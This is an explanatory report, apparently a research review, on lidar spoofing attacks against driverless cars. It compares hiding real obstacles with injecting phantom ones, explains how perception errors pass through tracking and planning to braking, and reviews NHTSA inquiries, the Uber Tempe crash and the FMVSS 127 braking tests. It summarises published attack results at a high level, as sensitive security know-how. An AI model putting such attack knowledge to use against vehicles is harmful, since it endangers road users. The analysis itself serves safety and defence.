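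These percentages are also imprecise because there were so few runs. At 60 km/h, a car covers 10 m in 0.6 seconds. If the lidar scanned ten times a second, four runs would yield about 24 scans for each 10 m stretch, and a success rate of 96% would mean that the attack failed in one of them. Scans within a run are also not independent, since good aim in one scan usually carries over to the next. The tests are good evidence that the attack can work at speed, but they are too limited to show whether it fails 1% or 10% of the time.

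### Phantoms at speed

The same road tests included phantom obstacles, but only on an older sensor with a predictable scan. The team created a false wall ahead of a car driving at 60 km/h and counted the false points as the car approached it. The average count rose from 248 points at 50 to 60 m to 1,016 at 20 to 30 m, then fell to 410 in the last 10 m.

These are counts of points, and the team did not report how often a detector mistook them for an obstacle at that speed, so there is no phantom success rate to compare with the 96% for removal. A phantom still seems likely, because 200 well-placed points were enough to fool some detectors in earlier work, and a self-driving vehicle stopped for a false wall in a separate test at up to 15 km/h.

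A phantom also does not have to last as long as an attack that hides a real obstacle. An attacker hiding a pedestrian has to keep them hidden until it is too late to brake, and a few detections in a row can be enough for a tracker to confirm them. A false wall only has to last until the software accepts it, perhaps a few tenths of a second. Sato and colleagues similarly argue that an injection attack could cause hard braking even if it succeeds in only a few scans.

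The evidence on the two errors is uneven. Attacks that hide obstacles have been tested on newer lidars in road tests at normal city speeds, with a strong result on one of the lidars. The physical evidence for phantoms of a chosen shape comes from older sensors, and the evidence for newer sensors comes mostly from simulations based on laboratory measurements. Replacing a fleet's older lidars with models that randomise their timing would probably protect it more against phantoms than against hidden obstacles.

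Two papers published in 2026 suggest that lidar sensors are still vulnerable. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, which presents a prototype of a more secure sensor, describes most commercial lidars as fundamentally vulnerable and warns that an attack can make them miss pedestrians. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* similarly concludes that existing sensor features do not prevent such misses. Both base this assessment on earlier experiments, so they do not independently confirm that the sensors on sale in 2026 would fail.

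### From test roads to commercial fleets

It is hard to say how well these attacks would work on a robotaxi, because the researchers tested lidars that anyone can buy. Waymo, which runs the best-known driverless taxi service, uses its own sensors, which are not sold, so Sato and colleagues could not include them in the nine-lidar study. The team behind the road tests acknowledges that robotaxi companies may also have undisclosed protections. That team notified companies that use lidar for automated driving before publishing, and Cao and co-authors informed lidar manufacturers and the developers of the driving software they had tested.

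These experiments also used public detectors, such as those in Apollo and Autoware. Detectors varied so much in the nine-lidar study that results from public software are a poor guide to how a private system would respond. A commercial system could do better, particularly if it combines several kinds of sensor, but it could also have weaknesses that outsiders have had no chance to find.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone spoofing the lidar of a commercial driverless fleet. The documented interference is much cruder. In *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, Tangermann (2026) describes a man in Denver who boxed in driverless taxis with cones and threw eggs at them, and mentions earlier cases of people slashing tyres or setting the cars on fire. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For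 Months* that police had counted around 30 egg attacks in the city by late November.

A taxi that stops for a cone can affect traffic in much the same way as one that stops for a phantom, although the cone is a real object and the perception software is right to report it. Anyone can buy a cone, while stopping a robotaxi with false lidar points would take expensive equipment and considerable skill. That may be one reason why nobody is known to have done it.

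The lack of reports is weaker evidence about attacks that hide obstacles, because these leave no marks on the car and the operator, who holds the sensor recordings, may be the only party able to recognise one. Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by December 2026, so spoofing is presumably very rare or absent on the roads they use. That record is not evidence of how the cars would respond to an attack, since none has been reported against them.

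## When does a detection error become a crash or an emergency stop?

Most of the experiments described so far ended at the detector's output. Fusion, tracking, prediction and planning come between that output and the brakes, and each can correct an error, pass it on or make it worse.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, found that an attack can often fool a detector without affecting the vehicle. They took published attacks that hide stop signs from cameras, measured on a real road how often each detector missed the sign, and fed those rates into a simulated vehicle with a tracker, planner and controller. The most effective attack succeeded against its detector 71% of the time, but the simulated vehicle still stopped at the line in every run, at speeds of 40 to 56 km/h. The attacks worked poorly at close range, so the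 tracker always picked up the sign before the vehicle needed to brake.

The team then redesigned the attacks to account for the whole vehicle, which raised the share of runs in which the vehicle failed to stop from zero to around 70%. The later stages had blocked the original attacks but protected much less against attacks designed to get past them.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 121 papers on sensor attacks against self-driving cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how each attack's errors would travel through the vehicle's software. They used expert judgement to rate the errors on a few coarse scales. Continuity, for example, is low if an error affects a single scan, medium if it affects several but not reliably, and high if it affects every scan. Fifteen security researchers each reviewed the analysis of a paper they knew well. At least 90% found it largely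 correct on every point of accuracy, but only 53% were satisfied with how it handled uncertainty. The survey is therefore more useful for explaining why an attack might fail than for estimating how often it would fail.

### Fusion

If an attack removes a car from the lidar's point cloud, a camera may still detect the car. Zhang and colleagues consider sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors) a serious obstacle to attacks on a single sensor, but they found little research that measures its effect. Researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation (working out the vehicle's own position) against systems that use sensor fusion. Most published success rates therefore come from tests in which no other sensor could check the attacked one.

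Sensor fusion can also let an error through, depending on how the software handles disagreements between sensors. The tracker in *Multi-Object Tracking with Camera-LiDAR Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2024) starts following an object only when the camera and lidar both detect it. This rule would exclude a phantom that appears only in the lidar data, but it would also exclude a newly visible car whose lidar points an attack has removed.

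### How long a miss must last

Once a tracker has confirmed an object, a brief miss usually does no harm. The tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* fills a short gap by assuming the object keeps its speed and direction. *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) describes a camera-based tracker that keeps a confirmed object for half a second without a new detection. The planner may also wait before dropping an obstacle. Autoware's obstacle-stop module can keep the nearest obstacle for a set time after it vanishes, unless a new one has appeared.

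A removal attack that starts after the vehicle has detected the object must outlast these delays. If the attack hides the object from the start, the delays give no protection because there is no track to preserve. In the road test on the sensor with randomised timing, the detector missed the pedestrian in every scan from 70 m down to 30 m, so a tracker would have had no detections to carry forward.

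*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* reports that, in simulated highway driving, the vehicle crashed in 27.3% of runs when the car ahead disappeared from its perception for more than 0.4 s, and in none when its perception was undisturbed. In stop-and-go traffic, crashes were less common, but the vehicle came within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% with undisturbed perception. The researchers inserted these errors directly into the perception output, so the results don't measure how easily an attacker could cause such a gap in detection.

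Intermittent detection caused a different problem in the same simulation. When the detector alternately found and missed an object from scan to scan, the vehicle repeatedly braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs. Counting misses would score each detection as a success, even though the switching itself made the vehicle unstable.

Some software retains detections for much longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on the camera systems of four popular car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. The team thinks one major reason may be that these systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign from such a system has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign, whereas a false sign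 needs to be recognised only once.

Even over a short approach, repeated chances to recognise a sign make it harder to keep a real sign hidden and easier to get a false one detected at least once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances. An attack that hides a real sign 90% of the time on each chance would hide it on all ten in only 35% of approaches. A false sign that works 10% of the time on each chance would work at least once in 65% of approaches.

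A lidar tracker cannot retain obstacles in this way, because cars and pedestrians move. It retains them for about a second, which gives weaker protection against misses, and it usually requires more than one detection before it registers a phantom as an obstacle.

### How long a phantom must last

Published accounts appear to disagree about how long a phantom obstacle must persist to make a vehicle brake. According to Zhang and colleagues, it must persist over multiple scans before the vehicle treats it as a stationary obstacle and brakes. Sato and colleagues think a few scans can be enough to cause hard braking.

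The two positions are closer than they sound, since "multiple" and "a few" could both mean three. The survey also rates continuity as medium for lidar phantoms and high for lidar removals, so it too ranks phantoms as less demanding. The remaining difference depends on how much confirmation a particular vehicle needs before it brakes.

The tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* confirms an object after three matched scans. The night-time tracker requires at least five detections and a track at least half a second old, so it would not output a phantom that lasted only three scans. *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes a tracker that counts detections within a recent window, so an object can qualify even if it is missing from some scans. An emergency-braking system that works directly from the point cloud may not use a tracker's confirmation.

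The highway simulation tested braking controllers with and without a confirmation requirement. Without one, a phantom triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and in 72.6% of those cases it lasted less than 0.3 s. Requiring an obstacle to be present for three consecutive scans reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. Sato and colleagues are therefore right about a vehicle that brakes on little confirmation, while the survey's condition applies to a vehicle that waits for confirmation before braking.

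A phantom obstacle may last long enough to trigger braking but not long enough to stop the vehicle. In the simulation, 29.4% of false stops exceeded a deceleration of 6.5 m/s². At that rate, a vehicle slows by about 7 km/h in 0.3 s but needs about 2.6 s to stop from 60 km/h. A phantom that lasts three scans (0.3 s) would therefore cause a jolt rather than a full stop, unless the vehicle keeps braking after the phantom disappears.

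Features that protect against brief misses can also prolong braking for a phantom. If a tracker keeps a vanished object for one second, as Autoware's does by default, the planner may keep braking for up to a second after the phantom disappears, slowing the car by another 23 km/h.

Similar rules apply once the vehicle has stopped. Autoware can keep its previous stopping point when an obstacle's measured position shifts slightly, so noise in the data does not make the vehicle creep forward. A separate check, described in the Autoware Foundation's *Surround Obstacle Checker*, looks for anything within half a metre of the vehicle and by default waits two seconds before clearing the stop. Both precautions are sensible around real obstacles, but they can also prolong a stop for a false one.

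### Where an error must appear

Planners respond mainly to obstacles on or near the vehicle's path, so a phantom beside the road may have no effect. If the phantom is directly ahead but far away, the vehicle has room to stop gently. According to the survey, a phantom forces hard braking only if it appears close to both the vehicle and its path.

A convincing phantom is hardest to create at close range, because a real object there returns many points. Zhang and colleagues judge that false objects within 5 m are still difficult to produce against modern sensors and robust detectors.

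Software can also limit how hard the vehicle brakes for a late detection. Autoware's obstacle-stop module has an optional setting that caps the braking force for a sudden stop. This would reduce braking for a phantom that appeared at the last moment, but also for a real pedestrian detected only after a series of misses. With the pedestrian, the vehicle would depend on its emergency-braking component to stop in time.

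Prediction can turn a small position error into a large one. If an object's measured position shifts by 10 cm between scans taken a tenth of a second apart, the software may calculate that it is moving at 1 m/s. Over a three-second forecast, the 10 cm error becomes 3 m, which could put a parked car's predicted position in the vehicle's lane. Trackers smooth their speed estimates to prevent this, but a consistent error over several scans is harder to remove. In one experiment covered by the survey, errors in detecting a parked car caused the prediction software to forecast that it would move, and the vehicle braked hard to give way.

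### Research software and real vehicles

The result with the parked car may depend on the software the researchers used. Zhang and colleagues point out that Apollo may not predict the motion of very slow objects, so the same detection error would probably not affect its forecasts. Apollo also smooths an object's path before making a forecast. The neural network that earlier research had fooled runs only when an object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo's forecasts rely mainly on the lanes.

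Researchers often build a test system by connecting a public detector, tracker and predictor. Such a system lacks many of these ordinary safeguards, so it can make an attack look more dangerous than it would be against a system that has them.

Testing the detector alone can also make an attack look less dangerous, because evaluators might dismiss an unclassified object with a low confidence score. In experiments with a vehicle running Autoware, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, found that the later stages still treated a low-confidence phantom of unknown type as an obstacle. This policy is reasonable because debris on the road may not belong to any class the detector has learned, but it means that a weak detection can still stop the vehicle.

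### Tests with Autoware in control

In the 60 km/h road tests, a person drove the car, so a failure to detect a pedestrian could not affect the car's motion. Sato and colleagues therefore ran a second, closed-loop test in which the software drove a small experimental vehicle on a private road. They describe this as the first spoofing attack on a vehicle controlled by such software. The vehicle used an older lidar, and its software detected obstacles by grouping points into clusters.

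In the removal test, the vehicle drove at up to 5 km/h towards an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Without interference, it stopped 7 m short. During the attack, it failed to detect the mock car, kept driving and hit it. In the phantom test, the vehicle drove at up to 15 km/h on a clear road. Without interference, it continued normally, but when the attack created a false wall ahead, it stopped and stayed stopped throughout the attack.

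The team chose 5 km/h to avoid damaging the test facilities, and 15 km/h was the highest speed the road allowed. Both tests show that a spoofed error can pass through every stage between the sensor and the wheels, which testing a detector alone cannot establish.

The removal result is meaningful despite the low speed, because the attack must have kept the mock car hidden for almost the entire approach. At 5 km/h, the last 7 m take about five seconds, or roughly 50 scans at ten scans a second. The vehicle can stop within about a metre at that speed, including half a second to react, so even a late detection could have prevented the collision. At 60 km/h, the same 7 m take 0.4 s, so the attack would not have to last as long, but it would have to work on a much faster target.

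The phantom test supports the claim that a phantom can block a vehicle for as long as the phantom lasts, but it does not show how hard a faster vehicle would brake. Sato and colleagues do not report how sharply the vehicle slowed, and at the same deceleration, stopping from 15 km/h takes only a sixteenth of the distance needed from 60 km/h.

Sato and colleagues think crashes and hard braking at higher speeds are "very likely to be feasible". For crashes, this is a reasonable inference from two experiments. In one, a detector missed a pedestrian at 60 km/h, and in the other, driving software hit an obstacle at 5 km/h. But the experiments used different lidars, detectors and targets, and the team did not test a self-driving vehicle at high speed. They also give no success rate for the closed-loop tests, so it is unclear how reliably those results would recur.

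Another limitation is that the vehicle ran Autoware.AI, an earlier generation of Autoware. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Autoware.AI*, the foundation scheduled support to end in 2022 so it could concentrate on the current version. A vehicle running the current software might respond differently to the same errors.

Yahia and colleagues provide some independent support for the phantom result. Their vehicle also ran Autoware.AI, but used the neural network CenterPoint as its main detector. It drove at 8 km/h, in line with a parking-lot speed limit, and stopped in every run in which the attack produced a phantom. The stop was extremely abrupt when the phantom appeared only a few metres ahead. When it appeared earlier, the planner had more time to react, but the vehicle still stopped. The researchers also hid a real traffic cone from the vehicle's perception, but did not report testing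 whether the vehicle would then drive into it.

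## How do the safety costs of a miss and a phantom compare?

Missing a person in the vehicle's path usually does more harm than braking for a phantom. The harm from a phantom depends mainly on the traffic behind the vehicle, so the same hard stop can injure a motorcyclist on a busy street and hurt nobody on an empty one. Phantom stops are probably more common than collisions caused by misses, and US records link needless braking to several injuries.

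### Two emergency stops from 60 km/h

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 m/s) and can brake at 7 m/s². Its software takes 0.3 s to start braking after it detects an obstacle, and the car covers 5 m in that time. Braking takes another 19.8 m, for a total of about 25 m. If the car first detects a pedestrian in its path at 40 m, it stops about 15 m away from them.

If something hides the pedestrian until the car is 20 m away, only 15 m remain for braking. The speed at impact is then:

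Impact speed = √(v² − 2ad) = √(16.7² − 2 × 7 × 15) = 8.2 m/s

Here v is the initial speed, a is the deceleration and d is the distance left for braking. The car hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h, 1.5 s after detecting them. The 60 km/h road tests showed that such a late detection is realistic under attack for one newer lidar.

| Distance at first detection | Impact speed |
|---|---|
| 25 m or more | No collision |
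| 20 m | 30 km/h |
| 15 m | 42 km/h |
| 10 m | 52 km/h |
| 5 m or less | 60 km/h |

The first few metres of delay matter most. Detecting the pedestrian at 20 m instead of 25 m turns a safe stop into a 30 km/h collision, while a delay from 10 m to 5 m adds only 8 km/h. Steady braking removes the same amount of energy over every metre, so the car's speed falls fastest near the end of the stop, when it has little energy left. Missing the pedestrian for one scan (a tenth of a second) at 25 m leads to a collision at about 17 km/h, but the same delay at 40 m does no harm.

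Now suppose the road ahead is clear, but the car detects a phantom and brakes to a stop at 7 m/s². If no car is following, there is no collision. But suppose another car is following 1 s behind at the same speed, and its driver takes 1.5 s to react before braking equally hard. The gap is 16.7 m at first. By the time the second driver brakes, it has shrunk to 8.8 m and the front car is 10.5 m/s slower than the second. Both cars now slow at the same rate, so they keep closing at 10.5 m/s (about 38 km/h), and the second car hits the first about 0.8 s later.

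When both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the follower avoids a collision only if the time gap is at least as long as the driver's reaction time. With a gap of 1.25 s, the closing speed at impact falls to about 27 km/h, and with 1.5 s there is no collision. An automated follower with a 0.3 s delay would stop about 12 m behind the front car even from a 1 s gap. The phantom's duration also matters. If it vanishes after 0.3 s and the front car releases its brakes, the human driver behind is still about 14 m away when they react.

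The rear-end collision has the higher closing speed but would probably do less harm. If the two cars weigh the same, the crash changes the speed of each by roughly 19 km/h, and seat belts, head restraints and bodywork protect the occupants. The pedestrian has no such protection. A cyclist or motorcyclist who runs into the back of the braking car also lacks it, so a phantom could be as dangerous for them as a miss is for the pedestrian.

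### Needless braking in traffic

US investigators have examined several cases of needless braking. No public evidence links any of them, or the failures to stop described below, to an attack. The braking cases also include more than phantoms, because a car can brake needlessly for a real object if it wrongly predicts how that object will move.

The largest case involves cameras, not lidar. In *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, reports on its inquiry into 695,000 Teslas from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It counted 25,900 incidents and found no crashes or injuries. Drivers typically reported that the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead to cause it. Many described sunny conditions with shadows on the road. Some of the data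 were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

Losing 15 mph over two seconds is a deceleration of about 3.4 m/s², about half the deceleration in the worked example. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely, which helps explain why the traffic behind had time to adjust. NHTSA closed the inquiry in June 2026 without requiring any action, citing the low hazard and a steep fall in reports, from 45 in 2024 to 3 in the first half of 2026. It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that the cars had no defect.

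Harder braking in city traffic had worse results. In *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), NHTSA analysed 7,632 hard-braking events involving robotaxis run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, and concluded that the robotaxis had contributed to ten crashes. Four of these crashes involved vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and accounted for all the injuries.

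NHTSA's 7,632 events include any braking that passed certain thresholds, whether or not it was justified, so the figure is not a count of phantoms. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) gives three causes of unexpected braking: the software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could lose precision when that person was very near, or the vehicle could respond wrongly to a perceived risk ahead. Only the third resembles braking for a phantom obstacle.

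Cruise identified eight collisions that might be related to the fault but disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion, arguing that its vehicles braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. It still recalled the software on all 1,194 vehicles in August 2024, and NHTSA closed the inquiry that month. The fleet no longer operates. A Cruise vehicle seriously injured a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors later cut Cruise's funding and absorbed the company, according to Shepardson (2025), in *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*.

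Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a similar problem. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to hard braking by Zoox vehicles. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Claims Journal (2025) reports that two motorcyclists were among the injured. One of the two faults Zoox corrected could occur when a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. The cyclist was real, so the vehicle's mistake was braking harder than necessary. Zoox had updated all 258 affected vehicles by November 2024, and NHTSA closed the case the following March.

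All seven crashes with injuries in the Cruise and Zoox inquiries therefore involved a vulnerable road user. With so few crashes, the pattern could be partly chance, but it fits the worked example, in which harm depends on who is behind the car and how well protected they are.

Drivers of ordinary cars have also reported crashes after needless braking. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) refers to 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that "may relate" to false activations of the emergency braking systems in Honda CR-Vs and Accords. These systems do not use lidar. The figures include unproven allegations. Of the 1,294 complaints NHTSA had received directly from consumers, 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury.

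The Tesla inquiry, by contrast, covered unexpected slowing by cruise control and related driving features, which NHTSA distinguishes from emergency braking. The difference in braking force may partly explain why the Honda complaints include crashes and the Tesla complaints do not. In April 2026, a jury sided with Honda in a lawsuit over the system. In July, Honda offered new emergency-braking software for many of these cars. According to Honda's *Product Update* (2026), the change affects when the driver-assistance systems slow the car and by how much.

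### Blocked roads and lost trust

A phantom can also keep a vehicle stopped. The experimental vehicle that stopped for a false wall stayed there throughout the attack, and on a public road it would have blocked a lane. Transport Topics' *NHTSA to Investigate GM's Cruise Robotaxi for Braking Issues* describes driverless Cruise cars that became immobilised in San Francisco traffic in 2022, possibly stranding passengers. The reports do not establish that phantoms caused these stops, but a stop caused by a phantom would have much the same consequences.

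NHTSA later reviewed the immobilisations and found that none had led to a crash or injury. It judged that the danger depended heavily on where the vehicle stopped and whether other drivers could see it, and that its automatic hazard lights made it easier to see. A car that stops at the kerb may only delay its passengers, but one that stops in front of oncoming traffic is a hazard. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) concerns vehicles that could stop in front of oncoming traffic near intersections. Mislabelled double-parked cars were among the causes. Zoox knew of no resulting collisions.

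Repeated phantoms can also make people stop using a safety system. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that some owners who sued Honda claimed the needless braking had led them to stop driving their cars, although they could have switched the system off with a button. Switching it off ends the phantoms, but the system can then no longer help when the driver fails to notice a real obstacle.

### How Uber suppressed braking

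Designers can make a similar choice on behalf of everyone on the road. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The automated system was driving while a human operator supervised from behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

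The vehicle's radar detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, and its lidar detected her 0.4 s later, so she would not have counted as a miss if a miss means only that the software reported no object. But the software kept switching her label between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore predicted either that she would stay still or that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not determine that she was crossing into the vehicle's path until 1.2 s before impact.

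At that point, the system withheld braking for one second. Uber had added this pause, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. When it ended, the vehicle could no longer avoid the collision within the braking limits Uber had set. The design did not allow maximum braking solely to reduce the severity of a crash, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

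The recorded speeds suggest that the vehicle was about 22 m from the pedestrian when the pause began. If it had started braking at 7 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay instead of pausing, it would still have hit her at about 43 km/h. But Uber had also limited how quickly braking could build up, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 s. With that limit, the vehicle would have hit her at about 56 km/h even if it had started braking immediately. These rough estimates suggest that removing the pause alone would not have prevented the crash. The vehicle also needed to predict her path sooner or brake much more sharply.

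The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors. It separately found that the restrictions on emergency braking and Uber's decision to disable the car's factory-fitted emergency brakes had both increased the risk of testing on public roads. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with those brakes active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these results are probably a best case.

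After the crash, Uber removed the pause, kept the factory brakes active and changed the software to retain an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the same encounter, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. The company reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, though it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. The pause, which risked a late response, therefore seems to have been unnecessary, at least at low speed.

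### Gates, chains and floods

Failures to stop are not always so serious. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes 16 collisions between its driverless vehicles and gates, chains or similar barriers from December 2022 to December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to the barriers, so some may not have been misses in the strict sense.

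The company had updated all 1,212 affected vehicles by late December 2024 and filed the recall the following May. NHTSA closed a wider inquiry into Waymo in July 2025 without further action. According to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*, the inquiry had gathered 367 reports, including 109 crashes, one of which caused an injury. These totals include problems such as disobeying traffic controls, so they aren't a count of missed obstacles. But Shepardson reports that early in the inquiry, NHTSA noted that some vehicles had hit objects in plain view, which a competent human driver should have been able to avoid.

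Waymo has continued to recall software for related failures. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a vehicle on a faster road may detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers vehicles that may drive at speed into a motorway construction zone, either because they fail to recognise the zone or because they give too much priority to avoiding something else. The flooded lane, like the pedestrian in Tempe, shows why a low miss rate does not guarantee that a vehicle will stop when it should.

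### Is a miss always worse?

A miss can kill someone, but it is not always worse than a phantom. Waymo's vehicles hit 16 barriers without injuring anyone, while needless braking by Cruise and Zoox vehicles contributed to injuries. A vehicle can also miss an obstacle that it was never going to hit.

Whether misses do more harm overall is harder to determine. The total harm from each type of error is the number of errors times the share that lead to a crash times the average harm per crash. A type of error that is mild on average can therefore do more harm in total if it happens often enough.

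Rough figures exist for how often needless braking ends in a crash. Cruise had ten crashes in 7,632 events, or about one in 760, and four injuries, or about one per 1,900 events. Tesla's 25,900 incidents included no known crash. If those incidents were independent and representative, the true crash rate would probably be below one in 8,600, because the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate after n events without a crash is about 3/n.

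Neither figure reliably measures how often phantoms cause crashes. The Cruise events include justified stops, when a driver behind may see the same hazard and slow down early. That driver has no such warning of a phantom, so braking for one could be more dangerous than the average hard stop. The Tesla figure applies mainly to milder braking with a human driver ready to press the accelerator, which a robotaxi passenger can't do.

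No similar rate exists for misses, because most harmless ones go unnoticed. A passenger feels every hard stop but cannot tell when the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian on the pavement. Complaints therefore make phantoms look more common, relative to misses, than they are.

How the harms compare depends heavily on how often a miss injures someone. Suppose that one phantom stop in 1,900 injures someone, as in the Cruise data. If every miss injured someone, phantoms would have to be 1,900 times as common as misses to injure as many people. If only one miss in 100 did, phantoms would have to be 19 times as common. Either injury rate for misses is conceivable, depending on whether the count includes every object the detector overlooks or only those the vehicle is about to hit.

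Counting injuries also treats a bruise and a death as equal. NHTSA recorded no deaths in the Tesla, Cruise or Zoox inquiries, whereas the Tempe crash was fatal. Uber's fleet had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. NTSB did not report how many of these followed needless braking, and some drivers behind may have been inattentive. But the record is consistent with frequent minor rear-end crashes and a rare, much more serious failure to stop.

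When a person is directly in the vehicle's path, failing to brake is therefore likely to do far more harm than one unnecessary stop, as is usually claimed, and this justifies braking on fairly weak evidence. The strength of evidence required should depend on the traffic, because braking for a phantom is almost harmless on an empty road but much more dangerous with a motorcyclist close behind. Adjusting for following vehicles is difficult in practice. Cruise's software took them into account, and its wrong predictions about them were one cause of the unexpected braking.

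These rates also come from ordinary driving, so they say little about deliberate interference, which an attacker can time to do the most harm.

Crash records list some of the harm from phantoms as failures to stop. Uber delayed its vehicle's emergency braking to avoid false alarms, and the only death in these cases occurred with that delay in place. A comparison that counts only rear-end collisions as harm from phantoms leaves out the harm from what designers and drivers do to avoid them.

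## What do vehicle safety rules test for each error?

Vehicle safety rules test more thoroughly for missed obstacles than for phantom ones, and most of this testing is in good conditions. None of the US and UN rules discussed here, or the industry standards that support them, requires manufacturers to measure how often a vehicle makes either error while someone is interfering with its sensors.

### The US emergency-braking standard

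Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 (FMVSS 127) contains pass-or-fail tests for both errors. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 to require automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks, whatever sensors they use. In the document that explains the rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA estimates that the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

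The tests in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online text of the rule, are as follows:

| Test | Vehicle speed | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10–80 km/h | No contact |
| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h | No contact |
| Car ahead braking | 50 or 80 km/h | No contact |
| Adult crossing the road | 10–60 km/h | No contact |
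| Child crossing from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | No contact |
| Adult standing in the vehicle's path | 10–55 km/h | No contact |
| Adult walking along the vehicle's path | 10–65 km/h | No contact |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |
| Gap between two stopped cars | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of added braking |

The targets are dummies, and some of the pedestrian tests are in the dark. When the target is a stopped or slower car, NHTSA can also test at up to 100 km/h with the brake pedal partly pressed.

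NHTSA can test at any speed within a range, and a single collision is a failure. Many manufacturers and suppliers wanted to allow some failures, such as two in seven runs. NHTSA refused because the tests already take place in ideal conditions. One successful run is weak evidence of a low miss rate, since a car that hits the dummy one time in ten will usually pass a single run. But manufacturers cannot know which speed NHTSA will choose or how many times it will repeat a test, so they have a strong reason to aim for a much lower miss rate.

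The test conditions exclude most natural causes of misses. The road is dry, the sensors are clean, and no rain, fog or smoke affects visibility. The standard requires a vehicle to warn its driver if a blocked sensor degrades the braking system, but it does not mention deliberate interference. NHTSA also explains that no warning is needed when outside conditions weaken the system but the system does not adjust itself. The same reasoning might well apply to an attack that the software fails to notice.

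### Two tests for needless braking

NHTSA included the last two tests, driving over a steel plate and between parked cars, because needless hard braking can cause rear-end crashes. Steel plates cover holes at roadworks and are known to cause problems for some sensors, and city drivers often pass between parked cars.

The limit of 0.25 g is about 2.5 m/s². Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, wanted the rule to allow no needless braking, arguing that even 0.25 g could distract a driver. NHTSA replied that braking below the limit is hard to distinguish from wind and tyre drag and is unlikely to cause a crash. The limit is fairly strict, and some of the braking in the Tesla complaints would have exceeded it.

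Both tests use real objects that pose no danger, and neither reproduces an injection attack. They are also too short to reveal phantoms that occur at random. Each run covers about the last five seconds before the plate or the gap, so a car that braked for a phantom once an hour would do so in only about one run in 700. A car that never braked would pass both tests, so they are useful only in combination with the other seven.

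Several industry groups opposed the two tests, arguing that passing them is weak evidence about false braking on real roads. NHTSA largely agreed, calling the tests "by no means comprehensive", but kept them as a minimum.

NHTSA also considered requiring cars to record significant automatic braking, for instance whenever the system cut the speed by more than 20 km/h. This would have brought the rule closer to measuring phantom braking in everyday driving. Bosch, a parts supplier, objected that recorder data cannot show whether the system's decision was reasonable, and Volkswagen said that judging this would usually require camera footage, which most current cars cannot store. NHTSA deferred the idea to a possible wider review of vehicle data recorders.

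### Would stricter tests cause more phantoms?

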